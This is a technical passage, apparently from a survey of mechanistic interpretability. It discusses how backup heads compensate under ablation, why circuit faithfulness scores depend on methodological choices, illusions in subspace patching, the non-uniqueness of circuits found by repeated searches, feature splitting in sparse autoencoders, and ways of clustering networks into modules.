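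The case resembles the two kidneys, except that the backup heads are less alike. Four of them behave much like name movers when the model is intact. Two attend equally to both names, one tends to copy "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. It is hard to say whether a head like the last one is part of the mechanism for naming the indirect object or only becomes useful for it when something else breaks.

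Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. They also found late MLP blocks that lower the score of the model's most likely next token, which gives the model a second way to offset damage. If an early layer no longer raises that score as much, these blocks may lower it less.

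Work by Patrawala and colleagues suggests that something similar happens routinely in undamaged models. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the layer before it had written. The cosine similarity of the two contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 would mean no relation. Layers further apart did not show the pattern. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent.

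Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal link by rescaling one layer's contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing contribution. The researchers caution that such extreme changes put the model into states that never occur in normal use, and that the effect of removal may have a different cause from the corrections the model normally makes.

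Correction by later layers complicates a relevance test. Suppose a layer writes $a$ and the next layer writes $b - ca$, where $c$ is the share of $a$ that it reverses. Together they add $b + (1 - c)a$ to the residual stream. If a researcher ablates the earlier layer and lets the next one respond, the sum becomes $b$ and the measured loss is $(1 - c)a$. If the researcher freezes the next layer, as in path patching, the sum becomes $b - ca$ and the measured loss is $a$. Ordinary ablation gives the better answer here, because only $(1 - c)a$ survives in a normal run. With backup heads, freezing is better because it shows what the name movers contribute in a normal run, which ordinary ablation hides.

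A researcher who finds only a small effect therefore does not know whether another part has compensated or whether a later layer usually erases the contribution. Running both experiments at least reveals the discrepancy. The explanation may also differ between models. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction pattern in two model families, one of which was GPT-2, so that pattern is unlikely to explain the backup name movers.

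### Scores that change with the ablation

The 87 per cent score for the indirect-object circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate units, edges or longer paths; what values to insert; at which token positions to insert them; whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one; and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Each of the seven earlier studies they compare made a different combination of these choices.

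Miller and colleagues then scored the same circuit in several ways, each time measuring the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered. A score of 100 per cent means a perfect match. The score fell when they inserted values from single three-name sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every token position instead of only where the circuit did not include them. It rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of heads, and with edges at specific positions the median was well over 100 per cent. They find this last result the most worrying, because that version is closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Some other combinations gave scores below 0, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

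The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 98 per cent of the model's, but the average of the two percentages is 538, because the second prompt alone scores 1,000. Miller and colleagues found prompts that scored tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

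Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps to define the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while averages suit someone who takes this for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. Craver makes the same point in referring to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". Some of the disagreement is therefore harmless, since different questions can have different circuits as answers. This doesn't account for all of it, because the score also rose with the number of three-name sentences used to calculate the averages, and nobody who adds more of these sentences means to ask a different question.

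Later work has made the choice between units and edges look even more important. Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing circuits that ACDC had found for a copying task in five models of the Pythia family. One keeps only the circuit's edges. The other keeps every outgoing edge of any unit where a circuit edge starts, which amounts to testing units. Testing units raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the indirect-object circuit, however, testing edges gave the higher score. Since neither test always gives the higher score, researchers have to test the kind of part they claim the circuit consists of. Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches return different circuits for the same task, which the next section discusses. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving.

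### Patching a single direction

If features are directions in activation space, a researcher may want to patch one direction and leave the rest of an activation alone, which is called subspace activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this method can create an illusion. The patch may change the output as expected, but through a dormant pathway that the model does not use for the behaviour in a normal run.

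Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(c, d)$. $c$ is 0 for sentences about Rome and 1 for sentences about Paris, but no later layer uses it. $d$ is 0 for all sentences, but changing it would affect later layers. The model gets its information about the city from other activations.

Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a Paris sentence into a Rome sentence. The Paris activation $(1, 0)$ has a length of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and the Rome activation $(0, 0)$ has a length of 0. The patched activation is therefore

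$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

Patching along the direction $v$ changes $d$ and therefore the output, so $v$ appears to carry the city. But patching $c$ alone has no effect because no later layer uses it, and patching $d$ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both sentences. Patching the whole activation has no effect either. The patch along $v$ changes the output only because it mixes $c$, which differs between the sentences, with $d$, which affects the output.

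The Matching condition would rule this out because $d$ never equals 0.5 on a real sentence. But a search for the direction with the largest effect may well pick such a mixture. Makelov, Lange and Nanda also report the illusion in the indirect-object task, including for subspaces with more than one dimension.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept also meet it. Suppose, for example, that one neuron holds $x$, a second holds $z - x$, and the next layer adds them. Patching only the first neuron from a run with a different $x$ and the same $z$ changes the output, but patching both neurons does not. Both results match the city example. The first neuron's direction is again a mixture of the difference between the two neurons, which does not affect the next layer, and their sum,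 which does not vary with $x$. Yet the first neuron does hold $x$, and the next layer reads it.

Whether that neuron is a component depends on what "between" means, which the philosophers already disputed. The neuron lies on a path from $x$ to the output, but a second path cancels its influence. The city example is clearer because its patch depends on a value that never occurs. So the reply gives a good reason not to call every such mixture an illusion, but a successful patch is still not sufficient evidence of relevance. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) still cites the original warning among the findings that a plausible explanation of a model may turn out to be misleading.

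### Parts that the search leaves alone

Researchers sometimes leave parts of a model out of the search for components. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks, the layer normalisation or the embeddings (the initial encoding of the tokens) in their main experiments, so their 26 heads scored 87 per cent with all of these intact. In a side experiment, ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of the later blocks together reduced the logit difference from about 3.5 to −1.1. The task depends on these blocks jointly, although the circuit diagram does not show them.

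Researchers' choice of replacement values can also exclude a candidate part from a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so they knew what each connection did. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so that test leaves the edge out of the circuit, but zero ablation destroys the position information and so counts the edge as part of it. ACDC and two other methods seemed to fail on this model when they used values from other inputs, because the official circuit included the edge. Once Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the official circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit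 perfectly.

A network also adds constants, called biases, at many steps. Any ablation that uses real values leaves them out of the circuit, as it does the constant unit $k$.

Layer normalisation is harder to ignore because it can change the measured effect of other parts. It rescales the residual stream to a standard length before later parts read it. Suppose the stream contains only the outputs of two heads, which are at right angles to each other and have lengths 3 and 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 gives contributions of 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the shorter one, the total length is 4 and the remaining contribution rises to 1. If both support the right answer equally per unit of length, their combined support falls from 1.4 to 1.0, a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.6. The remaining head seems to have made up for a third of the loss, although its output before rescaling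 is unchanged.

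## Repeated searches that return different parts

In the five-unit network, a search that discards idle units keeps either $a_1$ or $a_2$, depending on which it tries first. Similarly, a researcher who repeats a search in a trained network with a new random seed, new prompts or a different algorithm often gets a different circuit, which may pass the same tests as the old one.

### Every circuit in a very small network

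Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests can ever single out one explanation of a behaviour. They applied to circuits the statistical idea of identifiability, which means that the data can determine a model's parameters uniquely. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), so its output is on when exactly one input is on. They ran every possible circuit in the network with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR without error.

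They then tried to say what each circuit computes by labelling its neurons with logic gates such as OR and AND. A set of labels counted as valid if it agreed with the activations at every step from input to output. Each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543.

A still smaller network, constructed here for illustration, shows how two sets of labels can both be valid. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and

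$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2(a+b)-1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2.$$

| Inputs that are on | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If we count $h_1$ as on at 1 or above and $h_2$ as on only at 3, then $h_1$ is an OR gate and $h_2$ is an AND gate. If we count $h_1$ as on only at 2 and $h_2$ as on at 1 or above, the labels are reversed. In both cases the output is on when the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off, which correctly computes XOR.

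We can decide between the two sets of labels with an intervention. When we copy $h_1$ from a run with one input on into a run with both inputs off, the output rises from 0 to 3. We would expect this if $h_1$ is the OR gate, because the copy switches it on. An AND gate would be off in both runs, so copying it should change nothing. The first set of labels correctly predicts the result of this swap, and of every other swap of a single neuron if we count any output above 0.5 as on.

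Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test, called an interchange intervention, in a second search that started from the algorithm. They took two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to those gates. They counted a match as perfect if swapping activations between runs always had the same effect as swapping the gates' values. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each algorithm, so the stricter test leaves many candidates in their example even though it settles the two-neuron one.

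The figure of 85 probably overstates the number of rival circuits. Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit produce the right output, so a circuit and a larger one that adds an idle neuron count as two. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they include two different algorithms that passed a causal test in the same network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

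### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

Language models are far too large for an exhaustive search, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and began with a method called DiscoGP. It gives every edge an adjustable score and uses gradients to find a small set of edges that can do the task while all other edges carry zero. They then added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier searches. The search minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and three other terms, which favour circuits that are accurate, circuits that are small, and circuits whose removal breaks the task.

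For the indirect-object task, this gave a circuit A with 1,158 edges and a circuit B with 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges. Their overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, was 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Across nine tasks, the overlap ranged from 4.1 to 11 per cent. Without the penalty, changing only the random seed gave overlaps of 18.5 to 26.4 per cent.

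Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC examines each layer's attention heads in an arbitrary order, and changing that order changed the circuit. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run. The circuits from attribution patching changed when Chen and colleagues replaced only the names in the prompts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many distinct mechanisms for one task. They argue that all of these mechanisms are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads of the indirect-object circuit, which take over only after damage.

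Their own results make it doubtful that B is an independent second mechanism. When they removed A's edges from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly below guessing, even though all of B remained except the 96 edges it shares with A. B scores 100 per cent when run alone. Either the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or edges that are set to zero when B runs alone disrupt it when they are active. An independent mechanism should still perform the task after A is removed, and in both cases B cannot. Running B alone shows what its edges can do when everything else is zero, which is not the case in a normal run.

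### How much of a core remains

After twenty searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. But twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly not all share an edge, and circuits made only from shared edges stayed above 90 per cent accuracy even with as few as 11 edges.

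Chen and colleagues searched within those 11 edges and found a set of three that scores 86.7 per cent on its own. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

These three edges may not compute the answer the way the full model does. The head is one of two that Wang and colleagues classed as negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, the part of the head that determines where it attends receives no input, so the head should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. That would be enough to score "Mary" above "John"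 in most sentences without locating her name.

The role of the core also depends on how researchers define the task. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges, no search found a circuit more than 80 per cent accurate on the full set of prompts. They did find accurate circuits without these edges after dividing the prompts by the order of the names and searching each group separately.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that such circuits must exist. They argue that there are so many sparse circuits that at least two with few edges in common must have nearly the same effect on the output. Even if the effects of edges roughly add up, as this argument assumes, it shows only that the two circuits behave like each other. The proof also requires both to behave like the full model, which Chen and colleagues state without deriving, so the case for many circuits depends on the experiments.

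### Different edges that do the same work

Makou and colleagues varied the prompts instead, and tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. In their copying task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, and added a control group that mixed all four. They ran three ACDC searches for each of the five groups in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

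Circuits from the same band had slightly more edges in common than circuits from different bands, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared what the circuits do:

- They took the edges found in only one band and added them to the edges found in every band. This improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the edges' own band.
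- In the largest model, three circuits from the same band shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their edges. Across all five models, circuits did about as well on the test prompts from another search of the same band as on their own.
- They copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. At the best layer, the model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, in all but the smallest model.

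A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check this, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the model used different parts for each rule. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

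Makou and colleagues again found circuits with different edges but similar function in a second task, making a verb agree with its subject. But their circuits did not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a head, so these tests could miss specialisation at those levels.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies share an author, Jingcheng Niu, but their titles seem contradictory. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues for many mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues for a single one.

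| | Chen and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small, with a check on Pythia-160M | Five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Main task | Indirect-object identification | Copying a word |
| Value on edges outside the circuit | Usually zero | Value from an altered prompt |
| Overlap between repeated searches | 18.5 to 26.4 per cent, or 4.1 to 11 with the penalty | 38 to 80 per cent within a band |
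| Tested whether circuits are interchangeable | No | Yes |

Most of the disagreement is about what "mechanism" means. Chen and colleagues count each different set of edges as a different mechanism, while Makou and colleagues define a mechanism as a computation, which many sets of edges can perform. Both studies support the claim that repeated searches find different edges, and neither supports treating the result of one search as the only circuit for a task.

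The two papers also seem to disagree about whether the circuits have a common core, but they define the core differently. Chen and colleagues count only edges that appear in all twenty circuits. Makou and colleagues tried a similarly strict rule, but in their largest model the edges found in all five groups of prompts recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. When they kept edges found in at least three of the five groups, they closed 99 per cent or more of the gap in all but the smallest model.

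Whether circuits A and B perform the same computation is still a factual question. The three-edge circuit suggests that some accurate circuits for this task work differently from the model. A direct test would be to copy activations at shared heads from a run of A into a run of B and see whether the output changes as it would within a single circuit.

A and B look much more alike when compared by heads and MLP blocks instead of edges, with an overlap of 64 per cent. But each circuit includes about 70 per cent of the model's heads and blocks, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent. The 64 per cent overlap is therefore weak evidence that the circuits have the same components.

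Some disagreement between search methods also arises simply because one method finds a circuit that works and the other doesn't. Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with the attribution method EAP-IG and found that circuits of equal size overlapped by 28 to 60 per cent. But at those sizes, the EAP-IG circuits gave the correct output on at most 15 per cent of prompts in the four larger models.

### One feature or several

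The same problem arises before the search for a circuit begins, when researchers choose the candidate units. If the units are features, they often come from a sparse autoencoder. This small network takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and computes

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The vector $f$ contains one number for each entry in a dictionary of directions, which are the columns of $W_d$. A common form of training minimises

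$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

with each direction fixed at length 1. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of $x$. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, so that only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers then examine the text that activates an entry and treat the entry as a feature.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower entries may replace a single entry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Suppose a model represents a year as the vector $p + c_1$ and a price as $p + c_2$, where it adds $p$ for any number, $c_1$ for years, and $c_2$ for prices. The three directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1.

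- With one entry, the best direction lies between the two vectors. The entry responds to both years and prices, so it looks like a feature for numbers.
- With two entries, the autoencoder can use one for years and one for prices, and reconstruct both vectors exactly.
- With three entries, it could recover $p$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, which are the directions the model uses. But each vector would then need two active entries with a total activity of 2. Separate entries for years and prices need a total of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training favours them and leaves the third entry unused.

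If the text also contains numbers that are neither years nor prices, the third entry can represent those. It will then look like a general number feature, although it stays off for years and prices. A researcher who ablates it to test whether the model needs to recognise numbers will find no effect on sentences about years.

Williams and colleagues observe that researchers get more or fewer features depending on their experimental choices and have no principled way to choose between the results. The same uncertainty applies to a circuit built from features. Makou and colleagues suggest that features might remove some of the ambiguity that arises when one head does several jobs, but they leave open whether circuits made of features are any more unique.

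### Stricter tests

One response is to look for a criterion that fewer circuits can meet. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for an entirely different one just because it has one more neuron. They suggest borrowing from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

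Another approach is to make the behaviour more demanding. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with a method called Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between two searches was 6.4 per cent when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

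This helps but does not make the circuit unique. Makou and colleagues also required ACDC to match the model's full output and still got different edges across runs. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But repetition takes a lot of computing time, about 736 GPU hours for their full set of searches on the copying task.

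### Classes of equivalent circuits

Researchers could instead accept that many circuits are valid and ask which ones give the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. It offers a way to test two models for this without first identifying the algorithm either one uses.

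The test makes variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures how well a linear map can convert the internal representations of one model into those of another. In each of $n$ rounds, it checks whether the first model is closer to its own variant than to the second model, and then makes the same check for the second model. If $s$ is the number of times a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

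$$1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right|.$$

If the algorithms are the same, a variant should be no closer than the other model, so each check succeeds about half the time. This makes $s$ close to $n$ and the score close to 1. If the algorithms are clearly different, both checks always succeed, so $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

The test worked well on transformers with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01. Pairs within the sorting group averaged 0.43, so the score also reflects partial similarity. On the indirect-object task, pairs from the same family (GPT-2 or Pythia) averaged at least 0.73, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. Earlier manual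 studies had also found that the two families use different circuits.

This approach does not fully solve the original problem, because the researcher has to decide which parts lie outside the circuit before making any variants. Someone who started from Chen and colleagues' circuit A could alter almost all of circuit B, and vice versa. The definition also depends on which correspondences between neurons and steps of the algorithm are allowed. If any correspondence is allowed, almost any circuit can count as an implementation of almost any algorithm.

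### Letting the purpose decide

Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true decomposition to find. Biologists can describe a neuron's firing or the ion channels that produce it, depending on what they are studying, and neither level is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should likewise judge a decomposition of a neural network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, feature splitting may not be a problem.

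This answer works well when the two descriptions are compatible. "Number" and "year or price" can both be correct, just as "neuron" and "ion channel" can. Someone who wants to know why a model writes a digit may need only the broad feature, while someone investigating wrong dates needs the narrow one. Likewise, a circuit for all indirect-object prompts and a circuit for one order of the names are answers to different questions.

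But a researcher's purpose can't settle which direction a later head reads. In the example of years and prices, the model writes the same direction $p$ for both. The head might read $p$ alone and respond equally to years and prices, or it might read $c_1$ and respond only to years. Researchers can find out which by changing $p$ and $c_1$ separately. A dictionary with one entry for years and one for prices hides the difference, because each entry mixes the two directions.

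The pluralist reply also doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed so that differences in purpose could not explain the results. In the two-neuron example, calling $h_1$ an AND gate leads to a false prediction about what happens when its value changes, whatever the researcher's purpose. Researchers can reasonably choose between two explanations by convenience if both make the same predictions about every possible intervention. Otherwise, they can test the explanations by performing an intervention on which the predictions differ.

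Searches can return different circuits even when the researcher's purpose is the same. For example, ACDC may return a different circuit if the researcher renumbers the attention heads in a layer.

Researchers can still use their purpose to decide how to combine the results of repeated searches. For a short explanation, they can keep the edges that most searches return. A monitor needs to cover every route the computation might take, so researchers building one should keep every edge that at least one search returns. That set may be large. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on indirect objects, it came to more than a fifth of the edges in GPT-2 small, and the twentieth search still added 141 new ones.

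## Measurements of how strongly parts interact

ACDC and similar methods start from a behaviour and search for the parts that produce it. Researchers who use interaction strength can instead divide the whole network into groups of units first, then ask what each group does. They don't have to choose prompts or a target behaviour, but they need a measure of interaction and a rule for where to divide the network.

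### Clustering neurons by their weights

Filan and colleagues divided image classifiers into groups of neurons with the normalised cut. For groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ it is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all links attached to each of its neurons. Dividing the result by $k$ gives the share of a group's link strength that crosses its boundary, averaged over the groups. Finding the best division is intractable for large networks, so the team used an approximation called spectral clustering. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of link strengths to place strongly connected neurons close together, and then groups neighbours. Eigenvalues are informative here, unlike those of the one-way matrix for a forward pass, because Filan and colleagues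 ignored the direction of each link.

Any network with uneven weights will cluster to some extent. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues also clustered copies of each network in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer, keeping the values but not their arrangement. In one experiment, they trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits with dropout, removed 90 per cent of the weights, and divided each network into ten groups. The normalised cut averaged 6.69 for the trained networks and 7.42 for the shuffled ones, and every trained network scored lower than all 320 of its own shuffles.

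Training had clearly arranged the weights into clusters, but the clusters were far from separate. About 67 per cent of a typical group's link strength crossed its boundary, compared with 74 per cent after the weights were shuffled. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier account of this work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reports that five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions.

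The later results were mixed as well:

- Six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.
- Networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually were not more clusterable than their shuffles, unless the team combined dropout with pruning (removing small weights).
- When the team asked for two groups instead of four or more, none of the digit classifiers clustered significantly better than its shuffles.
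- Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights had a normalised cut close to zero, because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The team retrained these networks, since the score said little about how the other neurons were organised.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form when a task has separate parts. They trained networks to add the class numbers of two side-by-side images, so a network could process each image independently before combining the results. In the control task, both images belonged to the same class and the network only had to name that class. Compared with the control networks, the addition networks were more clusterable relative to shuffled copies of themselves, but their normalised cuts were no lower. This weakly supports the idea that clusters reflect separate computations.

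### What happens when a cluster is removed

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters do anything distinctive. They split each cluster by layer and removed one piece at a time by setting all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

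They summarised the comparison in two ways. The Fisher statistic is high when unusually many clusters rank near the top of their comparison groups, and would average 0.98 by chance. The effect measure is the mean of $2x/(x+\mu)$ across clusters, where $x$ is a cluster's damage and $\mu$ is the average damage from its random groups. The last column below converts this mean into a ratio, for a cluster with exactly the mean score. All rows are for clusters based on weights across the whole network.

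| Network | Training images | Fisher statistic | Effect measure | Damage relative to a random group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Small convolutional | Digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Clustering therefore found some groups that mattered a great deal. But in three of the five networks, a typical cluster mattered less than a random group, so a researcher who treated every cluster as an important component would often be wrong.

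Hod and colleagues also looked for signs that the neurons in a cluster work on related things. The clusters were not specialised by image class, since removing one usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. The team then generated an image to excite all the neurons in a group as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image should excite them all if they respond to related features. For VGG-16, clusters based on weights scored about 9 to 16 per cent higher than random groups on this test. For the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, they scored about 23 per cent lower with one clustering method and 3 per cent higher with another.

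Hod and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can't show what a cluster is for. They present the method as a way to screen a network for groups that deserve closer study. That is a reasonable use, since the method is automatic and the clusters whose removal does the most damage are easy to pick out. But the removal test is what identifies those clusters, and it measures relevance, not how strongly parts interact.

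### Grouping units that are active together

In the same study, Hod and colleagues clustered neurons by how their activations varied together across images. They measured the strength of each link by the squared Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of numbers. Unlike raw weights, this measure does not change when a neuron is rescaled, because rescaling preserves rank order. The team had expected weights to give worse clusters than correlations, because weights contain no information about how the network behaves on real images, but they found no clear difference.

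The activation-based clusters did much better on one test. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the generated images excited them about twice as strongly as they excited random groups. This is partly expected, because neurons whose activations rise together on many images are likely to do the same on a generated image.

Correlation also groups units that have no effect on each other. In the five-unit network, $a_1$, $a_2$, $r$ and the idle unit $s$ all rise and fall with the input, so they are perfectly correlated and end up in one group. The unit $k$ never changes, so it has no correlation with anything, even though the output depends on it.

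The choice of measure also matters when researchers group features. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has one feature for years and one for prices, and half the tokens in a sample are years and half are prices. The two features are never active together, so a count of joint activity puts them in different groups. But their correlation is −1, so grouping by squared correlation, which is 1, the highest possible value, puts them in the same group. The researcher has to decide whether units that alternate in this way count as "active together".

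*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a better reason for grouping some co-active neurons. Suppose two neurons compute $h_1 = \max(0, u)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, v)$, where $u$ and $v$ always have the same sign, and a later unit reads $3h_1 + 5h_2$. We can replace the first neuron with $h_1' = \max(0, u+v)$, which equals $h_1 + h_2$, and have the later unit read $3h_1' + 2h_2$ without changing the result. The network's behaviour therefore does not determine what each neuron computes, and only the pair is a stable unit. The two neurons must switch on and off together for this to work, but their values while they are on need not be correlated. The same argument applies to attention heads in one layer that always attend to the same positions.

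### Removing directions that do not affect the output

The freedom to exchange $h_1$ for $h_1'$ is an example of degeneracy, where many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The loss-landscape approach tries to remove this degeneracy before measuring interactions. It defines a behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference, over the training inputs, between the outputs of a network with altered weights and those of the original. A change to the weights that leaves this loss at zero does not change the outputs on those inputs.

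Linear dependence between activations also lets some weights change without affecting the network's output. If one activation in a layer always equals the sum of two others, the layer's activations have no component along some direction, so the next layer's weights along that direction can take any value. If the next layer has 100 neurons, each dependence frees 100 weights, one per neuron.

The method represents each layer by new variables, called the Interaction Basis:

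1. It examines the activations over the training data and drops every direction along which they are always zero.
2. It measures how much the network's output changes when the activations move along the remaining directions, and drops those that have no effect.
3. It chooses new axes so that the remaining variables are uncorrelated over the data and have separate effects on the output, averaged over the data.

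In the five-unit network, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are always equal, so the first step merges them into one variable. This avoids having to choose which copy to include, but it also hides that the network can lose either copy and still work.

The Interaction Basis answers the objection that interaction depends on arbitrary choices of scale. If someone rescales or mixes the neurons in a layer by any reversible linear map, and adjusts the next weights to compensate, the method still finds the same variables, except for changes of sign and cases where several variables affect the output equally. That does not necessarily make them the right variables. The derivation also relies on two simplifying assumptions of independence, one about activations and their effects on the output, and one about different layers.

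### Adding links on a logarithmic scale

A researcher can look for modules by treating the new variables as points and their effects on one another as links. The authors expect to find some because modules that do not interact keep their degeneracies separate, where a degeneracy is a way to change the weights without increasing the loss. In their example of interacting degeneracies, the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^2$ and both weights start at zero. Either weight can change alone without increasing the loss, but changing both increases it. Separate modules avoid this restriction, so a modular network tends to have more degeneracy in total. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of loss landscapes, predicts that training favours solutions with more degeneracy.

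This argument gives a somewhat better reason to expect modules in a trained network than Simon's parable of the watchmakers, which gave little. The paper presents it as a heuristic, because non-modular solutions could be so much more common that training usually finds one anyway.

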